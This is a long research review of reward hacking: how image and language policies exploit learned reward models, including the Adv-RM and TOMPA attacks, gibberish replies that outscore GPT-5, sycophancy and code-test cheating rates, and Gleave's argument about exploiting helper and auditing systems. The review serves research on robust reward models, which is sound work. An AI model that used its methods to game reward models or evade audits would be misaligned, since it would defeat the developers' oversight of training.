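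Zhao and colleagues also trained more robust judges. They took 20,000 solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The smaller of the two judges accepted none of the ten replies on the three maths sets, and its verdicts still agreed well with those of human graders. The ten replies were not in its training data, but they were a fixed list, and a policy that keeps searching could find a different reply that the judge wrongly accepts.

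*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a defence that keeps searching for errors the scorer misses. A generator learns to turn correct steps into incorrect ones that the scorer still accepts, while the scorer learns to catch them. This should help against the kind of flawed mathematics that Skywork-1.5B rewarded. It may do nothing about the sentence that worked against Qwen, a promise to solve the problem step by step, because the generator succeeds only when its step is incorrect and that promise contains no error.

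## Image generators trained with and without the reward gradient

Tiwari and colleagues' two optimisers differed both in what they could change and in the information available to them. Image generators allow a cleaner comparison, because a developer can train the same generator on the same scorer either from scores alone or with the scorer's gradient. Training with the gradient requires output that varies smoothly with the generator's weights, which rules out ordinary language models.

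### Two ways to train on a reward

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of about 50 steps, guided by a text prompt, until a picture remains. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat these steps as a series of decisions. At each step the model computes a mean for the next, slightly cleaner picture and adds fresh Gaussian noise, so the probability of the step is easy to calculate. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), applies the usual policy gradient to these probabilities:

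∇θ J = E[ r(x₀) · Σₜ ∇θ log pθ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

Here J is the average reward, c is the prompt, xₜ is the picture with t steps left, and x₀ is the finished picture. DDPO generates 256 pictures per round, compares each score with the running average for its prompt, and makes the steps that produced pictures with above-average scores more likely.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, send the scorer's gradient back through the sampling steps instead. Their method, DRaFT, computes:

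∇θ J = E[ (∂x₀/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇ₓ r(x₀) ]

The factor ∇ₓ r(x₀) is the same gradient that an attack on the pixels would follow. The factor ∂x₀/∂θ is how much each pixel changes with each weight, and it converts the desired change in the picture into a change in the generator's weights.

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, introduced a similar method, AlignProp. Storing every intermediate result of 50 steps would have taken about a terabyte of memory. They reduced this to 15 gigabytes by training only small added weight matrices (LoRA) and recomputing most intermediate results when needed.

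Using the reward gradient doesn't necessarily increase the compute needed to train on each image. DDPO, which doesn't use the reward gradient, still runs a backward pass through the generator for each of the 50 steps. The version of DRaFT that needs the least compute runs a backward pass through only the last step.

### The generator's bias

Suppose a generator draws two-pixel images and has one weight, θ, which sets the brightness of both pixels. The scorer returns 3x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of the first and second pixels. An attack on the pixels would brighten the first and darken the second. When the generator is trained instead, the slope of the score with respect to θ is 3 − 1 = 2, so θ rises and both pixels get brighter. If the scorer returned x₁ − x₂, the slope would be zero and training would change nothing, although an attack on the pixels could still raise the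 score.

A real generator has many more weights, and training can change it a great deal, but it starts from pictures that look like its training data. Clark and colleagues showed the effect of this starting point by training a generator to make pictures of bears, dogs and mice that ResNet-50 would label as cats. The trained generator gave the animals visibly cat-like textures and mostly kept their shapes, whereas pixel attacks, which also follow the classifier's gradient, produce faint noise.

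The gradient is also less useful if the generator's weights stay fixed. Black and colleagues tested universal guidance, which uses the scorer's gradient to steer each picture as the generator draws it. For the prompt "wolf", guidance raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.14, and DDPO reached 6.63 after 20,000 scores. Guidance also took almost two minutes per picture, compared with four seconds for the generator retrained with DDPO.

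### How much the gradient saves

Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022. They used the names of 45 common animals as prompts and scored the images with the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates pictures from 1 to 10. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. This figure comes from a rerun that fixed a bug in the original DDPO experiment's reward.

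DRaFT's reported advantage is more than 200-fold. If that ratio refers to the queries needed to reach a score of 7.4, DRaFT needed fewer than 250, which is less than DDPO uses before its first round of updates. At four pictures per training step and one query per picture, 250 queries would last about 60 steps. The runs also differed in ways other than access to the reward gradient. DRaFT trained LoRA matrices, while DDPO trained all the weights of the denoising network, and the two used different learning rates and sampling settings.

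Prabhudesai and colleagues measured wall-clock time on four A100 processors, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and HPSv2, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures. AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. They call this a 25-fold speed-up, but their times work out to about 29-fold.

The target score of 2.8 was low, only 0.06 above the 2.74 that the generator scored on the training prompts before training. After 100 epochs, AlignProp had reached 3.30 and DDPO 2.87. The speed-up depends on the target, so no single ratio can summarize it. At a target of 2.9 it would be larger, and it might have no finite value if DDPO had levelled off before reaching that score.

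A rough calculation shows why scores alone are much less informative than the reward gradient. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed picture of 16,384 numbers (64 × 64 × 4). By the cosine formula for random probes of a linear scorer, one noise pattern and its score give a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.008. DDPO's estimate at any single step is worse, because the noise at the other steps also affects the score. DDPO still works because all pictures share the same weights, so the errors partly cancel over thousands of pictures.

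Shared weights also help where the generator starts with no successes to reinforce. Stable Diffusion initially never produced a correct picture for some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues argue that DDPO improved the model on these prompts only because the model also learned from easier ones in the same run. A reward gradient can point towards a better picture even if the generator has never produced one.

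### When more of the gradient makes training worse

The exact gradient runs through all 50 sampling steps, but it isn't always the best one to follow. Both 2023 papers varied the number of steps it passed through. These are the HPSv2 scores, with Prabhudesai and colleagues' figures divided by ten to put them on the same scale:

| Steps the gradient passed through | Clark and colleagues | Prabhudesai and colleagues |
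|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 0.350 | – |
| 10 | 0.343 | 0.314 |
| 30 | 0.312 | – |
| 50 | 0.303 | – |
| Random number from 0 to 50 | – | 0.330 |

Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grew explosively as it passed through more steps, and that capping its magnitude helped but didn't close the gap. Past 30 steps, the gradient was nearly perpendicular to the one from the last step alone. The growth comes from multiplying slopes across steps, which also makes gradient attacks fail on some defended classifiers.

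Prabhudesai and colleagues got better results from longer chains, provided the length varied at random. The papers used different settings and training lengths, so the table isn't enough to determine which choice is better in general. But it shows that two developers with the same access to a scorer can get very different amounts of reward from it.

### What over-trained generators drew

The two kinds of training gave the most clearly similar results when the reward favoured pictures that JPEG compresses badly. This reward isn't a learned scorer, because JPEG is a fixed program. DDPO rewarded file size, while DRaFT used a differentiable copy of JPEG and rewarded the difference between a picture and its decompressed version. After too much training, DDPO's pictures turned into unrecognisable fine-grained noise. DRaFT's pictures also filled with fine texture and lost their content.

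On the aesthetic predictor, DDPO turned naturalistic pictures into artistic drawings. The gradient methods improved the pictures at first, then produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. The predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so one picture can score well for every prompt. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off 95% of the units in the aesthetic classifier during training, but the collapse still happened. When Prabhudesai and colleagues sent the gradient through all 50 steps, their generator produced the same picture for every prompt within two epochs.

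These results don't establish that DDPO is less prone to collapse. Black and colleagues took the pictures they display from the last checkpoint before quality declined, which they chose by hand. The gradient methods also reached higher scores. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' tests on animal prompts, AlignProp scored 8.94 on the aesthetic predictor and DDPO scored 7.18. A method that reaches higher scores has more opportunity to pass the point where quality falls.

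Up to that point, the extra reward can reflect real improvement. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' survey, people preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's for quality 82.4% of the time and for how well they matched the prompt 63.6% of the time.

DDPO trained an image generator with a scorer that compared the prompt with a description of the picture from LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words. For prompts that asked for a number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture. One example had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. DRaFT could not have looked for this exploit in the same way, because LLaVA's description consists of tokens and the reward gradient can't pass through them to the picture. Training from scores works on more kinds of scorer, so it can also exploit more kinds.

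Both methods can penalise drift. For DRaFT, Clark and colleagues tested a KL penalty by training on HPSv2 and scoring the images with PickScore, another preference model. Training without a penalty and then shrinking the LoRA matrices by a constant factor worked better than either stopping early or penalising KL.

### A newer comparison at similar scores

Newer generators use flow matching, which also turns noise into a picture over many steps but learns a velocity for each point along the way. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, trained one such generator, FLUX.1-dev, on HPSv2.1. ReFL and DRaFT-LV use the reward gradient, while DanceGRPO uses only scores. GenEval checks whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for. The last column gives the share of pictures that trained raters judged excellent overall:

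| Training | Access | HPSv2.1 score | GPU-hours | GenEval | Rated excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.289 | – | 0.678 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | gradient | 0.298 | 16 | 0.656 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | gradient | 0.296 | 24 | 0.636 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | scores | 0.297 | 480 | 0.585 | 3.7% |

Using the gradient cut computing time by a factor of 20 to 30, close to the wall-clock ratio from 2023. For the same gain in score, it did not clearly make the pictures worse. Five raters judged the images for each of 500 prompts. Counting each prompt as one observation, a rate near 5% has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is too large to rank the three methods. The score-only method lost the most on GenEval.

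All three runs raised the reward by less than 0.01, whereas Clark and colleagues had raised an earlier version of that reward by about 0.08. The comparison therefore covers only mild optimisation, and a longer run might show a difference between the methods. Shen and colleagues also wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV as baselines for a method they were proposing.

### Whether the gradient encourages exploitation

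*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier hypothesis that ReFL and DRaFT exploit scorers more readily because they use the reward gradient. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that Flow-GRPO, which uses only the scores, seemed to exploit its rewards less, but that nobody had formally analysed why. Flow-GRPO also uses a KL penalty, so the difference may not come from access to the gradient.

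Generators trained only on scores, without the reward gradient, can still exploit the reward. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found that generators reached high scores on a wide range of rewards with unrealistic pictures full of artefacts. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of score-only methods, lists artefacts and oversaturated colours among the signs of late training. According to *GARDO* (2025), a KL penalty can prevent the worst cases but often slows training.

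The exploits a generator learns may depend more on the scorer than on whether training uses the scorer's gradient. Shen and colleagues report that training on HPSv2 leads to reddish pictures, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Score Matching* that many gradient and score-only methods estimate the direction towards the same KL-penalised optimum, which is a theoretical reason to expect similar exploits from both. Their errors differ, though. Gradient methods give steady but badly biased directions at the early, noisy steps, often because they score a one-step guess at the finished picture. Score-only estimates don't have this bias but become noisier at the late steps.

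Early steps mostly set a picture's layout, and late steps mostly set its colour and texture. One would therefore expect gradient methods to distort texture first and score-only methods to have relatively more effect on content. DanceGRPO's larger drop in GenEval score fits this, but it is weak evidence because each method was run only once.

The speed gap may narrow as score-only methods improve. Lee and colleagues redesigned one such method, and the new version reached a GenEval score of 0.97 with an estimated fifth of the training compute of an earlier version. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes another, which draws two slightly different pictures from the same starting noise and scores both. It then trains the generator to move along the difference between the pictures, in proportion to the difference in their scores. This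 gives a training direction without the reward gradient, and that direction always connects two pictures the generator can draw. Gradient methods are also improving. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) reports gains over the strongest earlier gradient methods on most measures.

In Shen and colleagues' experiments, changing the reward affected raters' judgments far more than changing whether training used the reward's gradient. Their method, SRPO, scores each picture with wanted words such as "realistic" added to the prompt, scores it again with unwanted words, and trains on the difference. This cancels preferences that don't depend on the added words, such as a tendency to give redder pictures higher scores. Raters judged 29.4% of the resulting pictures excellent, compared with 3.9% when the same gradient method used the ordinary reward. The ordinary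 HPSv2.1 score was 0.289 both before and after SRPO training.

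## Reinforcement-learning attackers inside and outside natural language

RL normally starts its search among fluent replies, but an experimenter can start it elsewhere without giving the attacker more information about the scorer. Adv-RM, from April 2025, and TOMPA, from April 2026, both use RL to train a policy to exploit a reward model, and both learn only from its scores. But TOMPA swaps every token the policy writes for another before the reward model scores the reply, so fluent text becomes gibberish.

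### Rewarding disagreement

A policy that simply maximises a reward model's score may end up writing good replies. To avoid this, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, the paper that introduced Adv-RM, uses a second reward model as a stand-in for quality. Write R₁ for the target's score and R₂ for the second model's, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker's reward for a reply y to a prompt x is:

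R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − 25, otherwise

The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the starting policy's replies to that prompt, and λ is 8, 10 or 12. (The paper gives the constant as −25 in a formula that already subtracts it. Taken literally, that would reward replies that miss the threshold, so the sign is presumably a slip.) With λ = 10 and a threshold of 0, four invented replies would earn these rewards:

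| Reply | Target's score | Second model's score | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models rate it highly | 2 | 2 | −18 |
| Only the target rates it very highly | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Target rates it just above average, second model very low | 0.5 | −3 | 30.5 |
| Both models rate it low | −1 | −3 | −26 |

The attacker therefore gains little from raising the target's score past the threshold, and far more from finding text that the second model scores very low. A reply that both models overrate earns a negative reward, which discourages the attacker from exploiting mistakes the models share. The paper acknowledges that Adv-RM can miss such errors.

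The attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, and its reward contains no KL penalty. Training uses RLOO, an RL algorithm related to GRPO, which compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt. After training, a filter keeps only replies that pass the threshold and have an R₁ − λR₂ more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary replies.

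The researchers first tested Adv-RM in a set-up like Gao and colleagues', with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The target and the second model were trained on the same data in different orders. Under a strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the target scored the reply above average while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts. Success fell to 73.3% without the filter, to 16.4% with equal weights on the two models, and to zero without the threshold. The zero makes sense because, without a threshold, the attacker can earn a high reward by writing text that both models rate as terrible.

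### Attacks on large reward models

The same paper describes attacks on three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public benchmark. Llama-Nemotron 70B served as the second model in the attacks on the other two, and an in-house reward model did so in the attack on Llama-Nemotron itself. Each attack produced a pair of replies, and it succeeded if the target preferred one reply while a judge preferred the other. For comparison, the researchers trained a policy on the target's score alone, for three times as many steps as gave the best replies:

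| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Ordinary RL, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

An attacker with 8 billion parameters could thus fool a scorer more than forty times its size. The paper's introduction claims success rates above 80%, but the rate for Nemotron 340B was slightly below 80% by the human judgements. Those judgements cover about 50 pairs per target, so the standard errors for the two Nemotron models are between 5 and 6 percentage points.

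Llama 405B agreed with people on two of the targets but not on Llama-Nemotron 70B. The researchers suggest that the attacks may fool language-model judges too. An attack also counted as failed if the judge changed its choice when the order of the replies was swapped.

Each target had its own weakness. Skywork-Gemma gave high scores to replies that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to replies without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, as one would expect when the reward favours errors specific to the target.

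### Retraining on the attacks

To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to its training data. In each pair, they labelled an adversarial reply as worse than an ordinary reply with an above-average score. They trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, added the new failures and trained again. After two rounds, Adv-RM could no longer find successful attacks.

In ordinary RL, policies trained on the retrained reward models also kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional reward model. In the gold-model set-up, the best gold reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a slower decline after the peak. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. Two rounds of attack and retraining, followed by policy training, took 672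 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for the conventional process.

Penalising disagreement during ordinary RL would be a simpler use of the second model, but it would add mostly noise while the policy is still choosing between reasonable replies. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 among Adv-RM's replies but only −0.05 among ordinary ones, so disagreement is mainly useful for identifying very bad replies.

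Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that the Adv-RM paper did not test its retrained models against standard attacks, such as gradient-guided token swaps. In their experiments, training against one kind of attack often protected poorly against others, and combining methods worked better. They also warn that small search budgets can make a scorer look robust. Their tests allowed 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 per text.

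### Searches that penalise unlikely text

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, keep their attacker close to natural language with a KL penalty of 0.1. Their attacker, the Hacker, maximises the reward model's score while trying to evade an Auditor, a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a reply is genuine. The Hacker's reward is:

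R(x, y) + 0.5 · ln A(x, y) − 0.1 · KL

Here A is the Auditor's estimate. If the Auditor gives a reply a 1% chance of being genuine, the Hacker loses about 2.3 points. The Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's replies. Afterwards, when a new policy trains on the same reward model, the Auditor reduces the reward for suspicious replies.

Beigi and colleagues compared this with several other defences, including their own run of Adv-RM. These are the results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B:

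| Training | Sycophancy | Average summary length | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 tokens | 43.7% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on Adv-RM's attacks | 47.6% | 198 tokens | 36.4% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on the Hacker's attacks | 43.1% | 184 tokens | 32.3% |
| PPO with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |

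Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Beigi and colleagues argue that Adv-RM misses this kind of error because reward models trained on similar data share it. The gap between the two retrained reward models fits that argument but is only four to fourteen units, depending on the measure. Most of the Hacker's advantage in the table comes from pairing it with the Auditor.

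Halving the Hacker's KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 made the resulting defence slightly worse, with sycophancy at 39.6% and cheating at 22.8%. Doubling the penalty from 0.1 to 0.2 changed little. So letting the attacker drift further did not make its discoveries more useful for protecting an ordinary policy.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search without training the attacker on the reward model's scores. Their method, REFORM, uses guided decoding. To write a bad reply that scores well, it starts with a policy trained on reversed human preferences. At each position it takes the policy's k most likely next tokens and chooses the token v that maximises:

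r(x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁v) + α · ln π(v | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The first term is the reward model's score for the unfinished reply, and the second favours likely tokens. If α were 0.5, a token four times less likely than its rival would need a reward score at least 0.69 higher to be chosen. This is a token-by-token version of the search that Kwa and colleagues left out of their Starling test, in which improbable text needs a higher reward score to be selected. It is only approximate, because reward models are trained on complete replies.

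REFORM was clearly better at finding good replies with low scores than random edits or prompting another model for variations, but it was no better overall at finding bad replies with high scores. Pathmanathan and Huang added both kinds of failure to the training data, enlarging it by about 10%, and retrained the reward models. The retrained models withstood padding, repetition and misspelling better on average, though they did slightly worse when harmful words appeared in capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other.

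### Scrambling the tokens

TOMPA, the attack in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), removes the attacker's bias toward readable text by placing a mapping between the policy and the reward model. In one version, the mapping is a random permutation of the vocabulary. If it replaces "the" with "Concat", "dog" with "onPressed" and "ran" with "jetzt", then when the policy writes "the dog ran", the reward model receives "Concat onPressed jetzt". The mapping stays the same throughout training, so the policy can learn which of its own words lead to high scores.

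In this version, the policy and the reward model use the same vocabulary. The permutation barely changes which strings the policy could produce, but it greatly changes their probabilities, and therefore the optimiser's inductive bias. A string of code fragments becomes as likely as the sentence it replaces.

In the other version, the policy and the reward model have different vocabularies. The policy's token IDs stay the same, but the reward model's tokenizer decodes them into different text. Any ID too large for the reward model's vocabulary becomes its last token, so the mapping also changes which strings are possible.

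Zhang and colleagues trained the policies with GRPO on 10,000 real user prompts, drawing eight replies of up to 2,048 tokens for each of 64 prompts per step. There was no KL penalty. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. For the final test, they drew eight replies to each of 100 new prompts and counted a success whenever a reply outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt:

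| Reward model | Text | Attack policy | Mean reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | GPT-5 answers | – | +17.48 | – |
| | Random tokens | – | −3.42 | 0% |
| | Different vocabularies | Qwen3-8B | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| | Random permutation | Llama-3.1-8B | +43.78 | 100% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | GPT-5 answers | – | +8.12 | – |
| | Random tokens | – | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| | Different vocabularies | Llama-3.1-8B | +16.86 | 97.9% |
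| | Random permutation | Qwen3-8B | +14.81 | 92.9% |

No independent judge graded the attack replies, but the printed examples are clearly poor. Asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one policy produced repeated strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule". The Llama reward model scored this reply 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63.

Before training, the Llama reward model gave permuted replies an average score of −18.15, well below that of random tokens, so scrambling alone didn't generally produce high scores. Still, nine of the policy's 800 replies (about 1.1%) already beat GPT-5's. At that rate, a training step with 512 replies would contain about six successes. GRPO could also learn from differences among the failures, since the reward model returned a graded score. Rewarded examples were therefore far less scarce than they were for Lyu and colleagues' policy,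 which couldn't discover its judge's weaknesses unaided because it had too few.

### A jump in the last 256 tokens

For the attack on the Llama reward model that used different vocabularies, Zhang and colleagues also cut the attack replies short and scored the remaining text. The shortest pieces had negative average scores, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was about +7 at 1,792 tokens, still well below GPT-5's answers, and above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

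The researchers infer that the high score depends on sequence length. But cutting a reply also removes its ending, which could contain a pattern that works at any length. Scoring the last 256 tokens alone, or moving them earlier, would help distinguish the two explanations.

A jump of this kind is unsurprising because GRPO used only the score of the finished reply and did not reward the policy for making the first 1,792 tokens score well alone. A limit of 1,792 tokens would have blocked these replies, though a policy trained under that limit might have learned others.

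### The price under a KL penalty

For an ordinary policy that writes directly to the reward model, most of these strings would be extremely unlikely. By the rule derived for gradient-found strings, a gain in score outweighs the KL penalty only if it exceeds β times the string's improbability in nats. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so 2,048 tokens chosen uniformly at random would cost:

2,048 · ln(128,000) ≈ 24,000 nats

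The permutation attack scored 26.3 points more than GPT-5's answers. That gain would pay for 24,000 nats only if β were below about 0.001.

The true KL divergence should be lower, because the strings repeat themselves and a language model soon assigns high probability to a repeated fragment. Suppose the first 100 tokens contribute 11.8 nats each and the remaining 1,948 contribute 0.5 nats each. The total is then about 2,150 nats, and the break-even value of β rises to about 0.012. A policy that varies its gibberish would have an even lower KL divergence, because the entropy of the policy's own output is subtracted. Zhang and colleagues don't report the strings' probabilities or any KL divergence, so the actual value is unknown.

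Developers use values of β both above and below this range. Cheng and colleagues used 0.001 for their maths policies, while Beigi and colleagues used 0.05 when training with the Auditor. At 0.05, a gain of 26.3 points would offset the penalty for 526 nats, or about 45 uniformly random tokens. These comparisons assume that the reward models use similar scales. Dividing all of Skywork's scores by ten, for example, would also divide the break-even value of β by ten.

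Adding the usual KL penalty to TOMPA would not discourage gibberish, because the penalty measures how far the policy has moved in its own tokens, before they are mapped to the text that the reward model scores. A fluent sentence would incur almost no penalty even if the reward model received it as code fragments. The penalty limits gibberish only when the reference policy assigns probabilities to the same text that the reward model scores.

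### What differs besides fluency

Comparing Adv-RM with TOMPA doesn't isolate the effect of the starting region, because the attacks also differ in their rewards, targets and definitions of success. Adv-RM rewards disagreement between two reward models, while TOMPA rewards only the target's score. To count as a success, an Adv-RM reply has to be worse than another reply according to a judge, whereas a TOMPA reply has to outscore GPT-5's. The success rates of 79% for Nemotron 340B and 100% for Skywork-V2 therefore don't show which attack is stronger.

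The training objective alone can make a large difference. Beigi and colleagues trained their Hacker with three rewards. The yield of verified exploits was 0.71 with the logarithm of the Auditor's estimate and 0.63 with a linear version. It fell to 0.44 when they multiplied the reward model's score by the estimate, because that reward also favored good replies.

Adv-RM also does not stay entirely within natural language. Zhang and colleagues describe its attacks as readable, but the attack on Llama-Nemotron put gibberish in the middle of long replies. The policy started from fluent text but could depart from it wherever that raised the reward.

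TOMPA's results don't separate the effect of the mapping from that of the policy either. The random permutation scored higher on the Llama reward model, while the different vocabularies scored higher on the Qwen one. In both cases the better attack used Llama-3.1-8B as its policy, so the choice of policy may have mattered more than the choice of mapping.

Zhang and colleagues did not run an attack without a mapping. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the same Skywork scores with and without the permutation would provide the missing comparison. If the run without the permutation ended in fluent text with lower scores, the policy's inductive bias would explain the difference, since both runs could produce nearly the same set of strings.

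## Do adversarial examples show that trained policies will cheat their reward models?

Adv-RM and TOMPA train policies for the sole purpose of fooling a reward model. Developers who train a chatbot want good answers, so the success of those attacks leaves open whether ordinary training ends the same way. A common argument for thinking that it does has four steps:

1. Every learned scorer has fooling inputs.
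2. Training a policy on a scorer is optimisation against that scorer.
3. Enough optimisation finds the fooling inputs.
4. So the trained policy will cheat.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, set out a version of this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). He distinguishes the main system, which will act in the world, from helper systems, such as reward models, which train or check it. He argues that a main system will exploit the mistakes of any helper whose ratings it learns from, and that many proposals for aligning AI with human wishes would therefore fail.

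The four steps don't show that a trained policy will cheat, because inputs that fool the scorer can exist without any particular policy reaching them. A policy learns to cheat only if it samples fooling replies during training and those replies outscore the honest alternatives, and it keeps cheating only if nobody corrects the scorer.

### Every learned scorer has fooling inputs

Gleave's best guess in 2023 was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit any machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task. Much of his evidence comes from image classifiers, which were still vulnerable almost a decade after researchers first described adversarial examples. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini speaks of "hundreds and thousands of papers" on defences.

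Gleave also claims that making a model more robust makes it less accurate, which he calls a robustness tax. DiffPure, one of the best defences at the time, classified 74% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 91% for the best undefended classifier. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 43% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255. If reward models face the same trade-off, a developer who picks the most accurate one may be picking one that is easier to fool. The trade-off isn't strict, since pre-training also makes image classifiers more robust.

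Gleave disputes the claim that these flaws will disappear as systems become more capable. He cites an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. His team trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. A later attack still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move.

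A system can therefore outperform people on average and still fail badly in the worst case. The Go result is weaker evidence about reward models, because the attacker really won those games under the rules, whereas a policy that fools a reward model gets a high score for bad output.

Gleave gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before transformative AI arrived, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. By "solve" he meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Smaller errors could remain, such as a system paying 10% too much in a trade because attackers tricked it.

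He gives an example of a harmless flaw in a reward model for a self-driving car. The model gives +1 for reaching the destination, −10 for crashing, and +3 for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on road signs. A policy trained on it might circle the block forever, but it would have no incentive to crash. We therefore can't infer how much damage fooling inputs would do from the fact that they exist.

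### Training a policy is optimisation against the scorer

How much pressure a helper faces depends on what developers use it for. Gleave gives these subjective ratings:

| Approach | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on a learned reward model | medium | high | high |
| Scalable oversight | medium | high | high |
| Imitation of people | medium | low | low to medium |
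| Iterated amplification | high | low | medium |
| Auditing tools | low | medium | low to medium |

Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Iterated amplification starts with a model that imitates people, lets it ask questions of copies of itself, and trains a new model to imitate the combined result.

RL gives a policy a strong incentive to exploit errors in the learned scorer, because the training objective is a high rating. Imitation rewards matching human demonstrations, so the policy gains less from the scorer's errors, but its performance stays at about the human level.

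An auditing tool supplies no training signal, but developers can still select for models that fool it by retraining after each failed check. Suppose a tool catches 90% of bad models, and a developer whose model fails the check changes the training recipe and tries again. If ten attempts in a row produce bad models and the tool's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

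Another objection is that developers can do without a separate reward model, because direct preference optimisation trains the policy on people's choices between replies. But the method is derived from the same KL-penalised objective as RL, so the policy may exploit errors in an implicit scorer instead. Rafailov and colleagues' experiments support this, since quality still rose and then fell under direct training.

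Training on a scorer optimises the score throughout, but it works "against" the developer only where the score and true quality disagree. Where they agree, raising one raises the other, and Gao and colleagues' gold reward improved for a good part of each run before it fell.

### Enough optimisation finds the fooling inputs

Much of the evidence that scorers have fooling inputs comes from gradient search. Query attacks also work, so Carlini's talk goes too far in describing gradient descent as basically the only way to generate adversarial examples. Policy training in text doesn't follow the scorer's gradient, so the evidence from gradient search can't show how much training a policy would need to find fooling inputs.

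Critics of Gleave's argument add that no reward model needs to withstand unlimited optimisation. Developers can alternate between training the policy, asking people to label its latest replies, and updating the reward model. The reward model then only has to score the current policy's replies accurately until the next update. If the policy finds an exploit, people see it among the replies they label, and the updated reward model penalises it. On this view, a lack of robustness means that training needs more human labels, but it doesn't make the final policy dangerous.

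Gao and colleagues' curve for RL gives a rough idea of how many updates this would take. If each updated reward model restarts the curve, the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to the distance the policy travels. This favours the critics, but it depends on the untested assumption that each new reward model is as reliable around the new policy as the old one was around the old policy.

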